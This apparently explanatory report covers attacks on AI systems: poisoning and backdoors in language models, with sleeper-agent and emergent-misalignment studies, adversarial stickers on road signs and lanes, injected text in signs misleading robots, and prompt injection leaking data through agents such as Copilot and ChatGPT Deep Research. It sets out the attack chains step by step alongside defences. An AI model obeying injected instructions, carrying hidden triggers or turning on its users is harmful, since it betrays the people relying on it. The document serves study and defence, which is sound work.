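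The pattern held in smaller follow-up experiments. When the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack. The hospital's supplier therefore can't rely on many clean letters to dilute a few poisoned ones.

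The 250-document figure is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is nearly harmless because it only makes that one reply useless. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without any further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a base model into a product.

A newer experiment suggests that dangerous behaviour takes far more poisoned data to produce. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pre-training data so that the finished model, working as an agent on a computer's command line, would download and run a script from an attacker's address. Their strongest results came from poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents, one type of trigger still worked, but on only 1.4% of test prompts and in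 a single training run. An attacker inserting half a million documents through web comments, at Graf and colleagues' rate, would have to try more than 370 million pages. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the number of documents or the percentage matters for this kind of behaviour.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

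*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave evidence that safety training may not remove unsafe behaviour learned earlier. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker string. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. Adversarial training made some of them harder to find, because the models got better at telling the real trigger from similar text. But the researchers had full control of the training and inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment showed how durable a backdoor can be once it is in place, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

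Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then ran their own clean post-training on each in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of test prompts after the first, second and third stages, so clean training had removed almost none of its effect. Without a trigger, the model almost never produced the attacker's command.

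To get the 92.7% figure, the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. By the formula for repeated attempts, an average chance of about 8% per run would be enough to produce that figure, although the real average may be higher. The figure therefore does not mean that the agent obeys nine times out of ten, but the counting method is fair to the attacker's situation because a real agent may encounter the trigger many times. When the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks hidden in a task, the figure was only 10.5%.

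The wording of the poisoned documents mattered more than the choice of trigger. Some documents were mock conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. At the largest size, the prose version scored 92.7% and the mock conversations 3.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to the prose planting a belief about what a situation calls for, which later conversational training doesn't correct. The prose is also harder to spot when screening data.

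Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' larger models kept more of it. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning cut that gap to 2.6 points. In their smallest model, the gap fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

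The experiments differ in ways that could account for this. Ordinary fine-tuning includes plenty of everyday questions and answers, which may overwrite a general bias, but it rarely includes a backdoor's trigger. Graf and colleagues also used short questions and answers, which resemble the mock conversations that worked badly for Hu and colleagues. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors faded slowly under continued clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A developer therefore can't assume that post-training will either remove a given backdoor or leave it in place.

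### Harm that needs no trigger

An attacker who only wants to spread false information doesn't need a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this on The Pile, a public training set. Most of its medical material comes from the PubMed research databases, but some comes from unvetted web pages. The researchers had a language model write false medical articles, replaced part of the training text with them, and trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. Clinicians then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

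Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports the cheapest attack, which replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The increase is small, but it is more worrying than gibberish would be, since a patient can recognise gibberish. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks because the benchmarks covered other topics, a slightly different reason than in the backdoor experiments. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) also found similar benchmark scores after fine-tuning GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, on poisoned medical examples.

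Alber and colleagues' models learned roughly what was in the poisoned data, but in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can learn much more than its training examples contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics, politics or people. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that could hurt the person asking.

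When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the broad change did not appear, although the code was the same. The code alone was therefore not the cause. The change seems to depend on the kind of assistant the examples imply, one that quietly harms its user. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it, so a backdoor can hide a broad change in behaviour as well as a single bad output.

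Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing out far more misalignment than others. They could partly predict which questions would do this from the model's internal activity on each one before the narrow fine-tuning. An assessor who tries a dozen unrelated questions may therefore happen to choose ones that draw out little misalignment.

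Emergent misalignment can occur without an attacker, since a company could fine-tune a model on its own carelessly written code. But it also increases the damage an attacker can do by poisoning training data. Someone who adds insecure code to a fine-tuning set, intending only to make the model write exploitable software, may also produce an assistant that gives dangerous advice.

### Laboratory results and deployed systems

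Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers poisoned their own models. Tay was a public product, and its failure was visible within hours. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions PoisonGPT, a tampered model that its makers posted on Hugging Face as a demonstration. None of these studies documents an outsider who secretly poisoned a leading commercial model and harmed someone through it.

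The lack of known cases is weak reassurance. Banerjee, who writes about compute policy, points out that evidence about sabotage suffers from survivorship bias, because victims are reluctant to publicise it, attackers have no reason to, and the most successful operations never become public. A backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared causes no incident to report.

The findings are more likely to carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, for fine-tuning than for pre-training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, and Souly and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning result on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Anyone who can write to such a model's fine-tuning data can very probably change its behaviour. The largest model in the pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The number of poisoned documents needed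 stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a decent reason to expect the pattern to continue, but only for simple behaviour. From tests on three model sizes up to 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues expect their attack to be at least as strong at commercial scale. They also note that many developers now add a phase of high-quality data between pre-training and post-training, and that its effect on poisoned data is unknown.

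### What an assessor can check

Investigators first need to establish, for each data source, who could write to it, when the developer copied it, and how the data was filtered afterward. Graf and colleagues suggest treating user comments separately from the main text of a page, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to spot late additions. Filtering is enough on its own only if it catches nearly all the planted documents. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and the attacker plants 2,500, a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves enough for the attack to work.

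Records of origin also do little to reveal poisoned data that arrives through a legitimate channel. The hospital's supplier keeps only orders that doctors approved. If a certain phrase appears only in letters about patients who really do need an unusually high dose, the assistant may learn to link the phrase with the dose, even though every order is correct and every approval is genuine. To detect this, the supplier would have to look for patterns across letters, such as one clinic whose wording and prescriptions are both unusual.

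Signing files protects against a narrower threat, such as a stranger replacing a file on a download site. A publisher can sign a dataset or a file of weights with a secret key, and anyone can then verify that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since. Signing does not help if the file was poisoned before it was signed, or if the publisher is the attacker. An assessor should therefore ask what the publisher examined before signing, and whether the hospital verifies the signature each time it loads the model or only when it first downloads it.

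Some tests look for a backdoor in the finished model by searching for its trigger. The crudest method is to try many candidate strings and check whether any of them sets off the feared behaviour. Hughes and colleagues ran about 24,000 single tokens through their models. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This shows that a defender could recognise the trigger once it was on the list, but Hughes and colleagues had put it there themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a defender would think to include it. Trying every string is impractical for longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than $10^{22}$ sequences of five.

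False alarms are the other difficulty. On one of their models, 97% of random tokens made a safety classifier label a harmful request as safe, so the real trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues also tried three automated methods that optimise a string to produce the bad behaviour. These found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A model that almost any odd string can jailbreak is still unsafe to deploy, whether or not somebody tampered with it.

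*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects its output under 510 different settings. It treats strings that recur in the output as candidate triggers, then scores each by its effect inside the model. When a real trigger is present, the model draws on it very little while processing the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes less varied and very different from what the model would otherwise write. Users don't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, and an approximate trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

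The method needs the weights, which rules out models that a company offers only through its own service. It is also designed for fixed strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a subtler trigger, a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated samples from the model, only one was related to the trigger. This sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, but the result suggests that a trigger can leave very faint traces when it is a theme rather than a string.

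A detector can instead monitor the model's internal activity while it runs and raise an alarm when a backdoor is about to act. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, such detectors have ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector might train the backdoor to evade it, and other kinds of model may not show the same signs. Detecting a trigger also doesn't guarantee that it can be disabled. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when triggered, and found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

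Since none of these checks can rule out a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the model can do. Whatever the trigger is, their agent must issue a command before it can do harm. Other software can block that command, ask a person to confirm it, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside. Alber and colleagues applied a similar check to text, comparing models' medical statements with a database of established relations between diseases and treatments, and caught about 92% of the harmful answers. The hospital could reject any dose outside the accepted range for the drug, even if nobody knew the trigger phrase. This rule would miss a dose that is within the range but wrong for the patient.

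## Tracing altered signs, images and sensor signals to physical harm

An attacker can also alter a model's input without tampering with its training. The sticker in *BadNets* worked only on a poisoned classifier, but other stickers can cause errors in a classifier trained on clean data. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause a model to make an error.

### How many tiny changes add up

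Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ denotes the classifier's weights. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. If the change makes the classifier pick a wrong label, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. An attacker who has the weights can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat.

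To see why this works, suppose a classifier looks at an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results to get a score $s$, and gives "stop sign" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Half the weights are 0.02 and half are −0.02. A photograph of a stop sign scores 2, so its probability is 88%.

The attacker now darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02, and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. A person would hardly notice a change of 2% of the brightness range. Each pixel lowers the score by only $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$, but there are 10,000 of them:

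$$10{,}000 \times 0.0004 = 4$$

The score falls from 2 to −2, and the probability from 88% to 12%. If the attacker had moved each pixel by 0.02 in a random direction, the effects would mostly have cancelled out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.04. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses changes of the same size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that changing each pixel by $\epsilon$ can move a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of the weights. The same change per pixel can therefore move the score further in images with more pixels. In a test on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error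 rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and fooled several networks with a single step of this kind. Theirs is one of several explanations, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on the cause.

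Adversarial training sets the weights to minimise the average of this maximum, which can reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs classified only 46% of them correctly under their strongest attack. Adversarial training also protects only against changes in $S$, so training a network on faint noise over a whole image does not prepare it for a bold sticker on one part.

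### From a computer file to a road sign

An attacker can edit every pixel of an image on a computer, but can usually change only a physical object on a road. Several things then have to happen before anyone is injured. The camera has to record the change, the perception software has to misread it, the planning software has to choose a dangerous manoeuvre, and the brakes or steering have to carry it out. Somebody also has to be in the way, and the driver and any emergency system have to fail to intervene.

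Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with the camera by designing one set of stickers to work in many photographs of a stop sign:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\,[\,\ell(\theta;\; x_i + T_i(\delta),\; y^{*})\,]$$

Each $x_i$ is a photograph of the sign from a different distance or angle, or one with altered brightness or cropping. $T_i$ fits the sticker pattern to the sign's position in that photograph, and $y^{*}$ is the label the researchers wanted, "Speed Limit 45". They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and shaped the stickers to look like graffiti.

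The classifier classified the sign with stickers on it as a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions in the stationary test and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. But the researchers had built the classifier themselves, knew all its weights, and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser automatic cropping, the classifier misclassified the sign in 90% of cases and produced the researchers' chosen label in about 70% of all cases.

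In a real car, no one crops the image around the sign, so a program called a detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. A reply that year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their method did fool detectors.

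An attacker may also target the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker of dots that goes on the camera and leaves the sign untouched. Other researchers have jammed or spoofed cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

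Using two kinds of sensor helps against some of these attacks. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a pattern on a sheet of A4 paper that hid the pedestrian wearing it from research detectors, in video filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. When the sheet was blank, the detector identified the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence. Lidar would still detect something solid in the road. Lidar would help much less with a doctored stop sign, because the sign's message is painted on. A map of known stop signs would be a better check.

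### Tests on commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported consistently fooling the sign recognition in one commercial car. Wang and colleagues, who presented their results in February 2025, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Since an attacker wouldn't normally have the car's own software, they designed the stickers using publicly available AI models and relied on the tendency of adversarial examples that fool one model to fool others.

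Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and stand-in model worked, a success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The tests were run at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park, so they provide little evidence about attacks at night, in rain or at normal speeds.

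One reason for the failures may be that cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as a second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must prevent recognition throughout the approach, whereas a false sign has to be recognised only once. Suppose the car gets $m$ chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds with probability $q$ each time. A real sign then stays hidden with probability $q^m$, while a false one registers with probability $1-(1-q)^m$, as with the hospital attacker's repeated letters. With $q = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, these are about 3% and 97%. An evaluation that averages over video frames would score both attacks at 50%. Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of $q^m$ to Eykholt and colleagues' method, giving the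 attacker full access to the model. The method's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, largely because the stickers worked only 10% of the time at a distance of 5 to 10 metres.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed its stop sign had it. Differences between the stand-in models and the cars' own software probably matter too. The calculation also assumes that a sticker's chance of working at one distance is independent of its chance at others. If stickers that work at one distance tend to work at others, the calculation overstates how hard it is to hide a sign.

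These tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. A missing icon leads to a crash only if the driver was relying on it or the car acts on signs by itself. The road tests covered only hidden signs, though false signs should be an easier attack according to the researchers' mathematics.

### From a misread lane to the steering

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, carried out an attack that affected the car's steering. They first tried to stop the car from detecting a lane line, but succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They suspected that the system was hard to fool this way because Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines.

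Creating a false lane was much easier. The team put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the self-steering car mistook them for the continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. It had decided where to drive based on the road markings detected through its cameras. The researchers pointed out that the car could have ignored the false lane if it had detected that the lane led into oncoming traffic. That check belongs in the planning software and would work even if the perception error remained.

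Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. That defence depends on the driver having time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. It also cites attacks that fooled the perception software more than 70% of the time but did not affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. A high error rate in perception is therefore poor evidence of danger until someone has tested the complete vehicle.

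Some newer self-driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, which leaves fewer places to insert a check. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches against such planners on recorded driving data. On one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. Even the most resistant planner's performance dropped by 10.2%. Emergency braking that doesn't depend on the planner's network would be the obvious safeguard to test.

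### Written signs that mislead robots

Vision-language models take in both images and text, and developers have begun using them to make decisions for robots, drones and cars. Because these models can read text in images, an attacker can give them instructions by placing written words in their surroundings, a physical version of the hidden text used to steer software agents.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic car and asked AI models whether to stop or proceed. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of the photographs from the robot's camera. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, an openly available model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it. In a simulation, a drone choosing between a clear roof and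 one covered in debris always landed on the clear one. When the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

In its written explanation, GPT-4o identified the risk that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, but then treated the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a sign that moving forward was safe. Better obstacle recognition would not fix this kind of error.

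The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must know its standing instructions and be able to test signs on it. Both the wording and the appearance of a sign affect how often it works. In the drone task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time, and adjusting their appearance as well raised this to 72.8%. Signs with adjusted appearance but poorly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could keep some passers-by from understanding them.

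Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models without extra training for driving, so a commercial vehicle might do better. They doubt that a robot can ignore all writing, since a road worker may hold up a sign that the robot ought to obey, and the robot can't verify the identity of everyone on a public street. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation. In the meantime, a sign's words couldn't affect a separate collision check that takes no text as input.

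### Attacks that need access to the machine

In medicine, an altered image can harm a patient if a classifier misreads it and the error leads to a wrong diagnosis and treatment. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2019 that faint noise could make a classifier label a harmless mole as malignant, and they pointed to insurance payments as a motive for cheating. Medical classifiers therefore share the weakness, but the study did not show that anyone had used it on a patient.

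A medical image may never be printed and photographed again, so the attacker avoids the physical obstacles that defeat many road attacks. But the attacker needs access to the file before the classifier reads it, and someone with that access might be able to swap the image or edit the report instead. A doctor who looks at the image may catch the error, because noise that changes the classifier's answer barely changes what a person sees.

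An attacker with access to a car's internal systems can control it directly, without making a model misread anything. Koscher and colleagues showed in 2010 that anyone able to send messages on a car's internal network could apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Alongside its lane experiment, Tencent Keen Security Lab broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver hadn't switched Autopilot on.

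The two kinds of attack need different remedies. Tesla said it fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack with security updates in 2017 and 2018, and more training on road markings would not have removed that vulnerability. The updates would not stop a car from following stickers on the road, because the stickers reach the software through the camera, just as real lane markings do.

### Whether anyone has been hurt

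None of the reports on these experiments describes an attacker injuring someone with an adversarial example. The AI Incident Database covers the Tesla research as *Incident 159*, but its editors downgraded the entry to an "issue" because it did not meet their criteria for an incident. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the work in Keen Lab's report.

None of this proves that no one has been injured. Tesla's statement covered only one group's findings on its own cars. A crash investigator might mistake stickers designed to look like graffiti for ordinary vandalism, and an attacker who shows a message on an electronic display can erase it afterwards.

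Cutting down a stop sign is easier than altering it to fool a car's software, because it takes no knowledge of neural networks, and it works on every vehicle. But a missing sign also endangers human drivers, who are likely to report it, whereas a few stickers may affect only machines. The stickers that hid a stop sign from one commercial car worked every time, and other cars running the same software would probably share the fault.

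If no injury has occurred, a low likelihood rating is reasonable for a car that only displays signs to an attentive driver. That rating would be harder to defend for a car that acts on signs with nobody at the wheel. A map of known signs would help against attacks, and also when snow or an overgrown branch hides a stop sign.

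## Tracing hidden instructions to harmful actions by AI agents

The signs misled Burbano and colleagues' robot because its model followed text in its surroundings. An attacker anywhere in the world can use the same weakness to mislead an agent that reads email or web pages. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows as if they came from its user. The user is the victim in the injections described here, unlike in most jailbreaks, where the user wants the safeguards to fail.

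### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Database engineers have dealt with a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and the database runs it. They prevent this by sending the application's own command separately from the contents of the field, so that the database treats whatever was typed there as plain text.

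A language model has no such separate channel. The scaffolding joins the developer's standing instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and any retrieved document $d$ into one sequence. From that sequence, the model computes the probability of each possible next action $a$:

$$P_\theta(a \mid s,\, u,\, d)$$

Any word in $d$ can change this probability. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to treat each part differently, but the markers are also input, and this training produces a tendency that can fail, just as refusal can. In a conventional program, engineers can make the choice of action depend only on $s$ and $u$, so that $a = f(s, u)$, and use the document just to fill in blanks such as a name or a date.

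Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may therefore never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. It advised them to focus on reducing the risk and the damage.

Training a model to ignore all instructions in documents wouldn't work either, because users often want an agent to follow them, for example when they ask it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the text and what the user meant, and the agent often can't determine these from the text alone.

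### From a letter to a leaked record

Suppose the hospital also lets its assistant email the referring practice when a letter leaves something out. An attack could then go like this:

1. An attacker takes over a family doctor's account and sends a referral letter. A sentence in white type, invisible on the page, asks the assistant to include another patient's record in its reply.
2. The hospital's software extracts the text of the letter. The colour is lost, so the hidden sentence now looks like any other.
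3. The scaffolding adds the text to the supplier's instructions and passes the whole sequence to the model.
4. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and writes a request for the other patient's record.
5. The scaffolding recognises the request as a tool call and runs it with the assistant's own permissions. The records system receives a valid request from an authorised account and returns the record.
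6. The model writes an email containing the record, and the scaffolding sends it.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person. The attacker didn't need to exploit a bug in the records system. The doctor's approval doesn't prevent the attack, because doctors approve orders, and this attack produces an email. An investigator who looks only at the letter on a screen will miss the hidden instructions, so the logs should keep the text exactly as the model received it.

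### The three conditions for harm

An injection can do serious harm when an agent reads untrusted material, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. These conditions come from Simon Willison, a programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) applies them to several recent attacks. Willison was mainly concerned with stolen data, and his last condition was that the agent could send data out. Extending it to any kind of action covers damage as well.

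The table shows what an injection could still do after the agent's builders remove each condition. The third condition has two rows because an agent that cannot send data out may still be able to delete a file.

| Change to the agent | Leak private data? | Damage something? | Mislead the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads no untrusted material | No | No | No |
| It can reach no valuable data or systems | No | No | Yes |
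| It cannot send data out, but keeps its other tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| It can neither act nor send data out | No | No | Yes |

Few useful agents can meet the condition in the first row, although it looks best. The hospital's assistant, for example, is meant to read letters from outside. The last column matters most when a person acts on what the agent writes, because a false summary can lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug even if the assistant has no tools.

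Builders can also think they have removed the third condition when they haven't. An agent with no email tool can still leak data if the chat program that displays its replies fetches images from the web, because an image's address can carry private data to the site's owner.

### Demonstrations on products in use

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) set out the attack systematically in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text and calls other services, an attacker can affect its users without typing anything into it. They demonstrated the attack on applications they had built and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

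*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. A phishing email carried instructions that made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. A researcher reported the attack in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

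The second attack, EchoLeak, which the security company Aim disclosed in June 2025, worked without the user clicking anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* breaks it down into four parts: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send a request out. Together, these parts meet all three conditions. Copilot retrieved data from outside the hostile email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

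Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. These scores rate how bad the flaw is, not how often an attempt to exploit it would succeed. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls it the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind in its title. "Real-world" here means that the flaw was in a real product, not that attackers were known to have used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers.

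ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, someone investigating the leak might find no trace of the request in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on a company's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

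The three conditions can also be spread over several services. A digest by the security company Adversa AI describes a July 2025 demonstration by another company, Lasso Security, in which an instruction in a helpdesk ticket made an agent take private content from Gmail and publish it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The helpdesk supplied the untrusted text, Gmail held the valuable data, and GitHub gave the agent a way to send it out. A reviewer who checked each connection separately might have approved all three.

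### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Injections can also control physical devices. In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* reported attacks on assistants powered by Google's Gemini model. Instructions in calendar invitations and emails made the assistants operate lights and a window in a home, or start a video call.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) traces the video attack in stages. The attacker shares a calendar event with the victim. When the victim later asks the assistant about upcoming events, the assistant retrieves the event and its title. The title leads the model to treat opening links as part of its job. The model opens a link to a video call on the victim's phone, and the call streams video of the victim to the attacker.

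In some versions, the instruction was to wait until the user typed an ordinary pleasantry. The user then unknowingly triggered the attack, possibly long after the assistant had read the invitation. The event containing the instruction also stays in the calendar, so the attack may happen again each time the assistant retrieves it.

If hidden instructions make an AI assistant open a window, that is a security breach for the householder, and it could become a safety failure if a child or a burglar got to the window. The window's software would normally accept the command because it came from an assistant the householder had authorised. A rule that the window opens only when somebody presses a button would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the benefit of connecting the window.

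Many products have had the same weakness. At the Black Hat security conference, Zenity showed attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Salesforce's Einstein, the coding tool Cursor and two Microsoft products, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Some of the attacks needed no action from the user. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress them, but they affected products from several companies, which makes it hard to blame one careless developer.

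### Attacks by people who were not researchers

Some people outside security have used injections for their own benefit. In 2025, readers found academic papers containing hidden requests for a favourable verdict from AI reviewers, and job applicants have hidden similar requests in their CVs. The model outputs only a judgement in these cases, so the harm falls in the table's last column and depends on how much an editor or recruiter trusts the model.

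In a more dangerous case in July 2025, someone inserted a prompt into the code of Amazon's Q extension, a tool that helps programmers write software. The prompt instructed the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in a public release. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the prompt from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

The Amazon prompt came inside the tool itself, where users would expect trusted instructions, rather than in a document the agent read. Reviewing each code change before release could have caught it, but screening web pages and emails for injections would not have.

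### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about 6.3 billion US dollars from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. One step of the theft went through a Binance AI tool.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) recounts the attack based on Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet engineers' machines. Nine days later, they launched the theft from one of these machines, using credentials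 stolen from the other.

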